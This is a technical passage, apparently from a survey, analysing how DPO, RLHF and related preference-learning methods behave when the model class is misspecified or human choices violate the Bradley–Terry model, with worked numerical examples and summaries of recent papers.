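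For long responses, the condition is a poor test of whether something has gone wrong. With β = 0.1, a 4-to-1 preference can offset a gap of up to about 14 nats in the reference model's log-probabilities. At one nat per token, a preferred response 20 tokens longer than its rival starts 20 nats behind, so it remains less probable. This is often harmless, because the gap reflects length rather than quality.

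As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a reward for making the dataset's chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO scored 35.1% on the strict version of IFEval, an instruction-following test, while DPO scored 34.0%. CPO may be useful, but the added term gives it a different optimum from RLHF, so it does not restore the equivalence with RLHF that DPO had lost. A developer worried about a badly ranked pair can also lower β, but this reduces variety and makes the model rely more on the estimated rewards.

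## What happens when the model cannot represent the target?

The convergence guarantee for PMLE assumes that the target model is one of the candidate policies, and the derivation of DPO assumes that the candidates include every distribution over responses. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so training can reach only a small subset of these distributions. If the target lies outside that subset, the model is *misspecified*, and training cannot reach the target even with unlimited data from perfect Bradley–Terry annotators. The result can then depend on which pairs annotators compared, and the trained model can reverse some of their preferences.

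### Projection onto the rewards a model can express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study this situation for DPO in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Each policy π in the class has an implicit reward, β ln(π/π₀), and the class can express only these rewards. If the model has d parameters, they form a set of at most d dimensions, whereas the true reward has a separate value for every prompt-response pair.

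With unlimited data, DPO provably performs the same projection as any Bradley–Terry fit, weighting each pair of responses by how often annotators compare it, but it projects only onto rewards that the policy class can express. If the class can express the true reward, the weights do not matter. Otherwise, they determine which preferences the fit gets right.

### Three responses and one parameter

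The example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response probability 1/3. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. No value of θ gives both responses 1 and 2 a higher implicit reward than response 3.

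Suppose that almost all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. People prefer response 1 with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and the fit reproduces this by setting βθ near 1. This also sets the implicit reward of response 2 to about −1. The model now predicts that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(2) = 0.88, but the true probability is σ(−1) = 0.27. At β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. Response 2, the best of the three, has become less likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 1 to 0.97.

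Gopalan and colleagues give this result in symbols. The table gives its values for β = 10 and adds other mixtures of comparisons. The last column shows the value of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty.

| Pairs compared | βθ | Predicted share for 1 over 2 (truth: 0.27) | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost all 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| All three equally often | −0.43 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
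| Almost all 1 and 2 | −0.50 | 0.27 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Almost all 2 and 3 | −2.00 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

In the last row the model moves in the right direction but too far, so the penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal occurs only when comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. In the paper's general setup, both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the reference model, so all three pairs are equally common and training improves the policy. The reversal therefore requires a different source of responses, such as a sampling model that gives responses 1 and 3 equally often and response 2 less than about 12% of the time. Such an imbalance is plausible because developers often train on responses from other models.

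The error would barely show in the training loss. If 98% of comparisons are between 1 and 3 and each of the other two pairs accounts for 1%, βθ is about 0.91. The average loss is then 0.598, compared with 0.580 for the true preference probabilities. A developer could find the error by checking each pair separately, but only if annotators had compared the rare pairs often enough.

### Why RLHF with the true reward cannot fall below its starting point

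RLHF can search the same one-parameter class without this failure, provided that it knows the true reward. The reference model belongs to the class, and its KL penalty is zero, so its objective equals its expected reward. The best policy in the class must have an objective at least as high:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ E_π₀[r].

The expected reward must therefore rise by at least β times the KL divergence. In the example with β = 10, the optimum is at θ ≈ −0.053, where the expected reward is 1.02.

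The argument assumes the true reward and exact optimisation. To learn that reward from comparisons, the reward model must come from a richer class than the policy, and in this example it must be able to score each response independently. If it could express only multiples of (1, −1, 0), it would learn the scores 1, −1 and 0 from the data about responses 1 and 3, and RLHF would produce the same policy as DPO.

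### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair that keeps DPO's single training stage. When β is large, the RLHF optimum stays close to the reference model and depends on the reward only through the sum

Σ π₀(a|x) r(x,a) ∇ ln π₀(a|x),

averaged over prompts. The gradient ∇ records how each parameter affects the log-probability of a response. If offsets δ(x,a) make this sum zero when they take the place of r, then adding them to the reward does not change the RLHF optimum. AuxDPO adds such offsets to DPO's implicit rewards and fits them together with the policy. They absorb the part of people's preferences that the policy class cannot express and that RLHF would ignore anyway.

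In the example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so responses 1 and 2 must have equal offsets. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) and the offsets (1.5, 1.5, 0). AuxDPO can therefore match all three preferences, whatever the counts, and it sets βθ to −0.5. The exact RLHF optimum for β = 10 is −0.53, and the difference disappears as β grows. Developers usually set β well below 1, where this argument gives no guarantee.

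The version for real data has two offsets per preference pair, one for each response. For large models, a penalty enforces the constraint approximately within each batch. The theory concerns a problem with many more responses than parameters, so the offsets can vary in many directions. A dataset usually contains far fewer responses than the model has parameters, and then typically only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly. The implementation keeps the offsets away from zero, so it probably must violate the constraint somewhat.

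AuxDPO still did well in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. The experiments used two benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and RewardBench 2, a set of chosen and rejected responses. Models were trained either on part of the same benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. In all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, AuxDPO ranked chosen responses above rejected ones more often than DPO did. When Qwen3 0.6B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, DPO lowered ranking accuracy by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

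They also scored the answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to the MMLU-Pro questions:

| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

These gains are weaker evidence that misspecification was DPO's problem. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only the last block of the network or a small adapter was trainable, as the theory predicts, but it also had a large advantage when every parameter was trainable. The offsets might help for another reason, such as reducing the influence of mislabelled pairs.

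### What carries over to PMLE

The projection result of Gopalan and colleagues extends to PMLE by a short derivation, although they do not analyse PMLE themselves. PMLE uses scores of the form γ ln π instead of β ln(π/π₀), so with unlimited data it projects the true reward onto the set of scores γ ln π that the model class can express. The true reward belongs to this set, up to a constant for each prompt, exactly when the class contains the target π* ∝ exp(r/γ).

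The reference model in the example is uniform, so it cancels, and every value of βθ in the table is also the value of γθ for PMLE. With γ = 1, the target gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If almost all comparisons are between 1 and 3, PMLE converges to 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The forward KL from the target is then 1.00, compared with 0.27 for a uniform policy that ignores the data. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the forward KL is 0.15, close to the 0.13 of the best policy in the class. Balanced comparisons nearly solve the problem here, but they are not guaranteed to in general.

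AuxDPO's repair is harder to apply to PMLE. AuxDPO can use gradients measured at the reference model because a large β keeps DPO near that model. A large γ instead pushes PMLE towards the uniform distribution over all strings, where those gradients are irrelevant.

PMLE may also be more exposed to misspecification than DPO when fine-tuning can change the model only slightly. DPO can always express a reward of zero by leaving the reference model unchanged, and it can express some small rewards by changing the model slightly. Near the reference model, PMLE scores all contain γ ln π₀, which varies partly with a response's length and wording. If annotators' preferences don't reflect those differences, fine-tuning has to remove them, and a slight change to the model may not be enough.

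### Which class is too small?

An early comparison of RLHF and DPO seemed to favour DPO under misspecification. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d_P features, up to normalisation. They measured the shortfall in expected reward from the best possible policy, π_opt. When the reward class contains the true reward, their bounds are, up to constants and logarithms,

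- RLHF: β KL(π_opt ‖ π₀) + √(d_R/n)
- DPO: β KL(π_opt ‖ π₀) + d_P/(βn)

RLHF and DPO share an error term that comes from staying near the reference model. RLHF can remove this term by setting β to zero, but DPO cannot, because DPO's other error term would become infinite. Setting β proportional to √(d_P/n) is best for DPO and gives a statistical error of order √(d_P/n). The difference between the two methods then depends mainly on whether the reward or the policy needs more features.

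If every reward in the class is wrong by up to ε somewhere, the bound for RLHF grows by 2ε, and more data cannot reduce this. DPO's bound grows by the smaller of 2ε and a term proportional to β, so reducing β as data accumulate makes the extra error vanish. However, Nika and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains the optimum of the RLHF objective, so their comparison only covers cases where the reward class is too small and the policy class is large enough.

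Without that assumption, the advantage can disappear. In the three-response example, when almost all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO keeps βθ near 1, so θ grows as β shrinks. The policy ends up always giving response 1, for a reward of 1. Other policies in the same class almost always give response 2, for a reward near 2.

Shi and colleagues allow either class to be too small. They assume unlimited data and judge both methods by the RLHF objective with the true reward:

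| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy class contains the RLHF optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy class lacks it** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can do better |

When the reward class and the policy class are both too small to represent the target but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, can outperform both in this case. When only the policy class is too small, online DPO does not always match RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to close the gap.

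One of their examples uses essentially the same policy class as the example from Gopalan and colleagues, but with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the errors balance and DPO stays at the uniform policy for any β, with an expected reward of 2/3. RLHF with β = 0.1 gives one of the two good responses more than 99.99% of the time, for an expected reward of almost 1. The result reverses if the policy can be any distribution but the reward model has only the restricted scores. The fitted reward model then gives all responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy uniform, while DPO finds the optimum.

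Even in the case that favours RLHF, the comparison depends heavily on the measure of success. With γ = 0.1, the PMLE target divides almost all its probability equally between the two good responses. The forward KL from this target is 0.41 for the uniform policy but 9.3 for the RLHF policy, which favours one good response and almost never gives the other. RLHF avoids the bad response but loses variety, and PMLE's guarantee uses the error measure that penalises this loss most heavily.

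Shi and colleagues tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was weak and the reward was accurate, while online DPO won when the policy was strong and the reward model was weak. Online DPO also won when both were weak, probably because this reward model was very weak. Each experiment used only three random seeds, and GPT-2 Large is very small by current standards.

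For language models, the policy arguably has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to assign each token a probability that already reflects how good the possible continuations are. The same argument applies to PMLE. Given the text so far, the target's probability for the next token is proportional to the sum of exp(r/γ) over every response that continues with that token. Even a simple reward can therefore require complicated token probabilities. Without a reference model to down-weight nonsense, the sum also includes every meaningless continuation.

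### Does a low loss ensure the right ranking?

A policy that cannot match the target may still rank responses correctly. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) study whether a low logistic loss guarantees correct ranking when the model class is restricted. They measure *ranking error*, the share of recorded choices in which the model scores the rejected response higher. They prove that no useful general guarantee exists if every model in the class gives nearly equal scores to some pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms. The theorem also assumes that the class can rank any single pair correctly and contains a model that scores all responses equally.

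Suppose that annotators always prefer the same one of two responses, but no model in the class can give the two responses scores that differ by more than 0.01. The lowest loss the class can reach on this pair is −ln σ(0.01) = 0.688. A model that scores the rejected response very slightly higher gets every comparison wrong, but its loss is about 0.693, only 0.005 above the minimum.

The paper's abstract overstates this result by suggesting that the ranking error can stay high while the loss goes to zero. Every wrongly ranked choice has a loss of at least ln 2, so a model with zero loss makes no ranking errors. The theorem concerns how far a model's loss is above the lowest loss in its class, and that lowest loss may be high.

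The bad case also requires annotators who always agree about responses that no model in the class can distinguish. If the class contains the true Bradley–Terry scores, annotators are almost evenly split between responses with nearly equal scores, so reversing such a pair adds little ranking error. Pinsker's inequality then limits the excess ranking error to √(2ε), where ε is now the excess loss. For example, if the excess loss is 0.005, the excess ranking error is at most 0.1. The negative result therefore applies mainly to misspecified classes.

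Mohri and Zhong recover a guarantee by requiring a minimum gap m between any two scores. The excess ranking error is then at most the excess loss divided by βm, if the model class has no approximation error. But a continuous model that prefers one response for some prompts and the other for different prompts must pass through a tie, so ordinary neural networks do not satisfy the requirement. Mohri and Zhong also prove consistency when the data are finite, annotators never contradict each other, and the model can enlarge its score differences without limit. PMLE cannot use this second result because it relies on annotators sometimes contradicting each other.

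Their practical remedy subtracts a margin m from the score difference inside the loss, so the preferred response has to win by a clear lead. A model with a limited range of scores may not be able to reach that lead. If it can separate scores by at most 2 and the loss requires 4, the best provable upper bound on ranking error is 0.53 for the logistic loss with β = 1 and 0.22 for the cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)³, where u is the score difference after subtraction. These bounds are guarantees, not actual error rates. In experiments, they scaled the margin to the difference in meaning between the responses and report that the resulting model's answers had a 58.5% head-to-head win rate.

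A margin would distort the preference odds that PMLE is meant to estimate. If people prefer a to b at odds of 4 to 1, the logistic loss with a margin of m = 1 is lowest when the model predicts odds of about 8.6 to 1. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but it overstates the odds, which PMLE uses to set how often the model gives each response.

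## What happens when human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model?

When human choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, no policy generates them through the PMLE formula, so PMLE has no target π* to approach. This is true even if the language model can express every distribution over responses. Choices can violate Bradley–Terry even when people rank the responses consistently. They also violate it when annotators with different tastes label the same data, and the fitted scores can then contradict the majority.

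### A consistent ranking is not enough

Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each with probability 0.7. The ranking a, b, c agrees with all three majorities. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, the log-odds of each preference are a difference of scores, and such differences cancel around a triangle:

[r(a) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(c)] + [r(c) − r(a)] = 0.

Here each preference has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The log-odds from a to b to c and back to a sum to 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85. Differences in scores would sum to zero, so no scores reproduce the three probabilities. For the Bradley–Terry model to hold, people would have to prefer a to c with probability 0.84.

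If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.58, 0 and −0.58. These scores predict probabilities of 0.64, 0.64 and 0.76, so the ranking is right but the odds are wrong for every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that some reward agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities form no cycle. The majorities here form no cycle, but PMLE also requires the reward to give the right odds.

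According to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model can describe the data if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair a and b that annotators compare, the number of times a beat b divided by the number of times b beat a equals h(a)/h(b). In the example, all three ratios are 7/3. The first two imply that h(a)/h(c) is 49/9, which contradicts the third.

The condition covers only pairs that annotators compare. If nobody had compared a with c, h-values of 49/9, 7/3 and 1 would have fitted the data perfectly. Any set of comparisons without a closed loop can be fitted perfectly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that alignment datasets usually compare each response only once. For a single prompt, we cannot tell from such data whether the Bradley–Terry model holds.

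Data with independently written winners and losers, like those from the strong and weak models described earlier, always meet the condition. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse: whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities. The real data may differ from that dataset. If one model samples both responses and a Bradley–Terry annotator picks between them, the winner and the loser are generally not independent. A lack of independence therefore does not show that the data violate the model.

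### Triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the *triangle-curl* to measure how badly preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. To calculate it, they sum the log-odds around a triangle of responses, square the sum, and average the squares over prompts and over triples of responses drawn independently from one sampling model. The triangle-curl is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds, apart from cases that have probability zero.

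In the example, suppose the sampling model gives each response a third of the time. Two-ninths of triples then contain all three responses, and the rest contribute nothing, so the triangle-curl is 0.85² × 2/9, or about 0.16.

Triangle-curl limits how much the misfit can cost. The *excess loss* of a set of scores is its average loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows every preference probability. For any class of scores, Wills and colleagues prove that

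lowest excess loss ≤ (approximation error)/8 + (triangle-curl)/24.

The approximation error is the mean squared gap between the score differences that the class can express and the best possible score differences. The best least-squares score for each response is its average log-odds against a random response. This is (0 + 0.85 + 0.85)/3, or 0.56, for a and −0.56 for c. The resulting score differences miss each of the three log-odds by 0.28, which spreads the discrepancy of 0.85 evenly over the triangle. In general, the remaining mean squared error is one third of the triangle-curl. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most 1/4, so a squared error raises the loss by at most one eighth of its size. The lowest excess loss is therefore at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. In the example, this bound is 0.0066 and the actual value is 0.0056.

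A larger network can reduce the approximation error but not the triangle-curl, which depends only on the preferences and the sampling model. Even reducing the approximation error may be hard, because the bound for neural networks shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. With 1,000 input dimensions and the smoothest scores the theorem considers, halving the bound requires increasing the product of depth and width by a factor of about 2²⁵⁰.

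There is also a lower bound on the excess loss:

lowest excess loss ≥ (q²/6) × triangle-curl.

It requires a number q between 0 and 1/2 such that every true preference probability, and every probability predicted by a model in the class, lies between q and 1 − q. The upper bound requires the responses to be independent draws from one sampling model and the log-odds to have a finite mean square. Ordinary networks violate the condition on predictions because their scores are unbounded. Wills and colleagues therefore clip the scores to a fixed range, and the bound holds for clipped networks of any size.

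With q = 0.2, the lower bound in the example is 0.0011. The proof establishes a better factor, q(1 − q)/6, which raises the bound to 0.0043. The gap between the two factors is much larger when the range of scores is wide. Clipping scores at ±5 requires q to be below 0.000045, which makes the published factor about 22,000 times smaller than the one in the proof. The example doesn't need clipping, because no scores, however large, bring the excess loss below 0.0056.

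The upper bound applies to PMLE as well as DPO because PMLE also fits score differences. Applying the lower bound would require limiting the range of the policy's log-probabilities.

### What pairwise accuracy does not establish

A low excess loss still guarantees that the model predicts choices almost as accurately as any predictor could. Accuracy here is how often the annotator chooses the higher-scoring response, with half credit for ties. Wills and colleagues show that the model's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss). This is the same limit as the earlier one on ranking error, but it holds even if the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. For the three responses above, the limit is 0.11, but the actual shortfall is zero because the scores rank all three correctly.

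DPO scores one response above another if training has raised its odds against the other relative to the reference model. A policy can therefore rank every pair correctly and still write poor text. Suppose the reference model names Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president 95% of the time and Cyril Ramaphosa, the preferred answer, 5% of the time. A policy that names Zuma 90% of the time and Ramaphosa 10% has raised the odds of the preferred answer, so it has perfect accuracy on this pair, even though it gives the wrong answer 90% of the time. A policy that names Zuma 0.9% of the time and Ramaphosa 0.1%, and otherwise writes nonsense, has the same odds and the same accuracy. Wills and colleagues likewise do not treat their accuracy measure as a measure of quality.

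For PMLE, high accuracy means that the policy itself usually gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other response. This rules out the first failure in the example but not the second.

### Two groups whose choices form a cycle

Preference datasets combine the choices of many people. Suppose that 40% of annotators belong to group 1 and 60% to group 2, and that each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Group 1 prefers a to b and b to c at odds of 9 to 1 each, and therefore a to c at odds of 81 to 1. Group 2 has the opposite ranking but weaker preferences. It prefers c to b and b to a at odds of 3 to 1 each, and therefore c to a at odds of 9 to 1.

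| Choice | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (60%) | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a over b | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| b over c | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| a over c | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The annotators as a group prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, although no individual annotator's preferences are cyclic. This happens because the logistic function flattens as probabilities approach 0 or 1. Group 1's score gap between a and c is twice its gap between a and b, but this raises a's share of the group's votes by only nine percentage points, from 90% against b to 99% against c. Group 2's vote against a rises by 15 points, from 75% for b to 90% for c.

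If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.05 for c, 0 for b and −0.05 for a. These scores rank two of the three pairs against the majority preference. This error would be hard to detect from the training loss, because the bound of triangle-curl/24 limits the excess loss to 0.0006.

PMLE with γ = 1 turns these scores into a pooled policy that answers a, b and c with probabilities 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. If each group instead had its own target model, and a system answered according to the target of a randomly chosen annotator, the probabilities would be 0.40, 0.18 and 0.42. The pooled policy answers b a third of the time, although b is neither group's first choice. With γ = 0.01, the value Yun and colleagues used for summarisation, the pooled policy answers c 99% of the time. PMLE thus preserves neither group's preferences at either setting.

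One comparison per person cannot fix this, because other mixtures of people could produce the same three percentages. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying hidden types of annotators requires rankings of three or more responses. With such rankings, a developer could fit a separate set of scores for each type.

### What a pooled fit optimises

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the scores are unrestricted, a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another response.

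This happens because, at the lowest loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number of wins. A response's predicted wins rise with its score, so one that wins more often overall gets a higher score. In the two-group example, c wins 52% of its comparisons with the other two responses, b wins 50% and a wins 48%. Response c scores highest because its margin over a outweighs its narrow loss to b.

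When a sampling model writes both responses independently, as in the PMLE theorem, the same argument ranks each response by how often it beats that model's responses, so the ranking depends partly on what the model tends to write. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Counting wins over the other colours gives 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red ranks first even though three of the five people prefer blue to red. Without green, which everyone ranks below red, blue would win. A sampling model that often writes a weak response of this kind can therefore change which strong response ranks first. Comparing every pair equally often does not prevent such reversals, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also found for a broader family of fits.

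Borda count also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the fitted reward discourages the chatbot from mentioning it. This harms the few students who need the grant far more than mentioning it would inconvenience the others. If hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every response, Borda count and average benefit give the same ranking. But no deterministic algorithm can recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone in every case.

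They also found the effect in a real dataset, HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds of choice scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a model into unsafe behaviour. The rate was 4% after training on harmlessness choices alone and 52% after training on helpfulness choices alone. Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response and then use a low percentile. This cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The rule is cautious because it penalises any response that annotators judge very differently, including some that a minority badly wants.

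### How much average benefit can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss in average utility across users. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers a to b with probability σ(k(u(a) − u(b))), where k expresses how consistently users choose (the paper writes β). A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any allowed policy can reach, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable average utility even with unlimited data.

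Some loss is unavoidable. Let k = 4.6, at which a user prefers a worthless response to a perfect one 1% of the time. Suppose 10.5% of users give a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining users give a utility of 0 and every other response 0.05. The two groups' votes cancel, so every comparison is a coin flip. Nothing in the data distinguishes a, although its average utility is 0.105 and that of the others is 0.045. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

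(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.34 for k = 4.6.

A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches this limit. Instead of fitting scores, it looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other allowed policy. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the annotators' votes. The distortion bounds of the methods compare as follows when k is large:

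| Method | No limit on distance from π₀ | KL limit on distance from π₀ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about k and k²/4 | can grow exponentially with k |

For k = 4.6, the exact upper bound on the distortion of RLHF without a KL limit is 5.5. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any k if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

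The exponential case arises when the data mostly concern a response that the policy cannot give. Suppose 4% of users give response b a utility of 1 and responses a and c a utility of 0, while the other 96% give c a utility of 1, a 0.22 and b 0. With k = 4.6, b beats c in 4.9% of comparisons and a beats c in 4.6%. If a and b each make up less than 0.8% of the sampled responses, nearly all their comparisons are with c, so the fit gives b a higher score than a. Yet people prefer a to b about 70% of the time, and a has five times the average utility of b. If the reference model gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c, a KL limit forces RLHF to choose mainly between a and b, and RLHF moves the policy towards b.

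A policy trained by PMLE without a penalty would mostly answer c in this case, which is also what most users want. But the problem returns if the developer keeps the policy near the reference model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the sampling model is the reference model, a case for which they have only the lower bound of about k. That case matters because the data then best cover the responses the policy can produce.

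These are worst cases, and the losses in typical populations may be much smaller. In the two-group example, suppose that k is 4.4 and that options a, b and c have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for group 1, and 0, 0.25 and 0.5 for group 2. The average utilities are then 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, the reverse of the fitted ranking. Maximising the fitted scores would therefore select c, but this would lose only a quarter of the achievable average utility. The calculation assumes that utilities can be compared between people, and there is no way to check that from preference data.

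### Does a richer representation help?

A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and computes a score from those numbers, so responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that the excess loss is the sum of two terms. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as identical. The *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no scores can reproduce, even after averaging over the responses that the embedding merges.

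In their example, annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each with probability 2/3. An embedding that merges responses 1 and 3 hides the cycle, so the agreement cost is zero and all the excess loss is embedding loss. An embedding that separates all three responses has no embedding loss, but the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 ln 2 (about 2.08), and all the excess loss is agreement cost.

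Dong and colleagues conclude that there can be a best level of detail, beyond which a richer embedding increases the total loss. Their theory does not establish this for the best-fitting scores. They assume that a richer embedding preserves every distinction a poorer one makes, so it allows any scores the poorer one allows. With unlimited data and exact fitting, the lowest total loss therefore cannot rise. In the example, the lowest total loss is 0.057 per comparison of different responses under both embeddings, and only the split between the two terms changes.

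Dong and colleagues observed the trade-off on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If each embedding refined the previous one, that minimum must have come from limited data or imperfect fitting. The rise in agreement cost still shows that a model can look consistent with the Bradley–Terry model merely because it leaves out differences between responses.

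The paper's main bound counts only cycles in the majority's preferences, so it would show no loss of agreement for the preferences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, which have no cycle. A second bound in the paper detects this case because, like triangle-curl, it uses the squared sum of log-odds around each triangle.

### The Bradley–Terry model as an approximation

Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry model by arguing that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. If a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several responses, stretching or compressing the scores doesn't change which one is picked. They also derive the model by assuming that each response has a true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. If the differences are normally distributed instead, the curve relating value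 differences to preference probabilities changes slightly, but the order of the responses stays the same. Because only the order matters, they argue, an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response is a winner can replace the Bradley–Terry loss. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs and found the classifier a workable alternative.

This defence applies to the preferences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, where the fit gets the order right, but not to the two groups, whose biases depend on the response in a way that the logistic assumption excludes. It is also much weaker for PMLE than for RLHF, because PMLE depends on the odds as well as the order.

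Some recent evidence on how often cycles occur comes from language models' own choices, which matter where developers use models as annotators. When models chose between films in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples formed cycles. Random choice under the Bradley–Terry model would produce 16% to 20%, and coin flips would produce 25%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a model's choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, much like the two groups above. Neither paper establishes how often cycles occur among human annotators, and a low rate would not show that the odds multiply as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

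### Preference models and objectives without a single score

A model can predict preferences without giving each response a score. It can read two responses together and output the probability that the first wins, but comparing K responses this way takes on the order of K² evaluations. The General Preference Model needs only on the order of K evaluations, because it gives each response a vector and computes the log-odds from two vectors with a formula that changes sign when they are swapped.

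*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this flexibility makes some simple patterns harder to represent. With two-dimensional vectors, a response beats those that lie within half a turn of it in one rotational direction. Three responses in a cycle surround the centre, so no fourth response can beat all of them. More dimensions solve this for some cycles, but no fixed number is enough for every cycle. The paper therefore adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term, which lets a clearly better response beat all the others. This improved results on RewardBench 2 by 1.23% with the small model Gemma-2B-it. The benchmark may understate the benefit, since it mostly tests whether a model ranks good responses above bad ones, a task in which cycles seldom arise.

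A preference model of this kind does not determine a policy, because it has no scores to convert into response probabilities. Nash learning gets a policy from its game. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study which versions of the game respect majorities. If one response beats every other by majority, ordinary Nash learning always gives that response. Otherwise, it randomizes among responses from the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it. Both properties hold even with considerable error in the estimated preferences, as long as the estimates correctly identify which response the majority prefers in each pair.

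Nash learning loses information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the running example, with odds of 4 to 1 for a over b and 2 to 1 for b over c, PMLE with γ = 1 produces response a 73% of the time, while Nash learning always produces it. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that this limitation is general, because even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, no smooth payoff computed from the preference probabilities guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to a target such as PMLE's.

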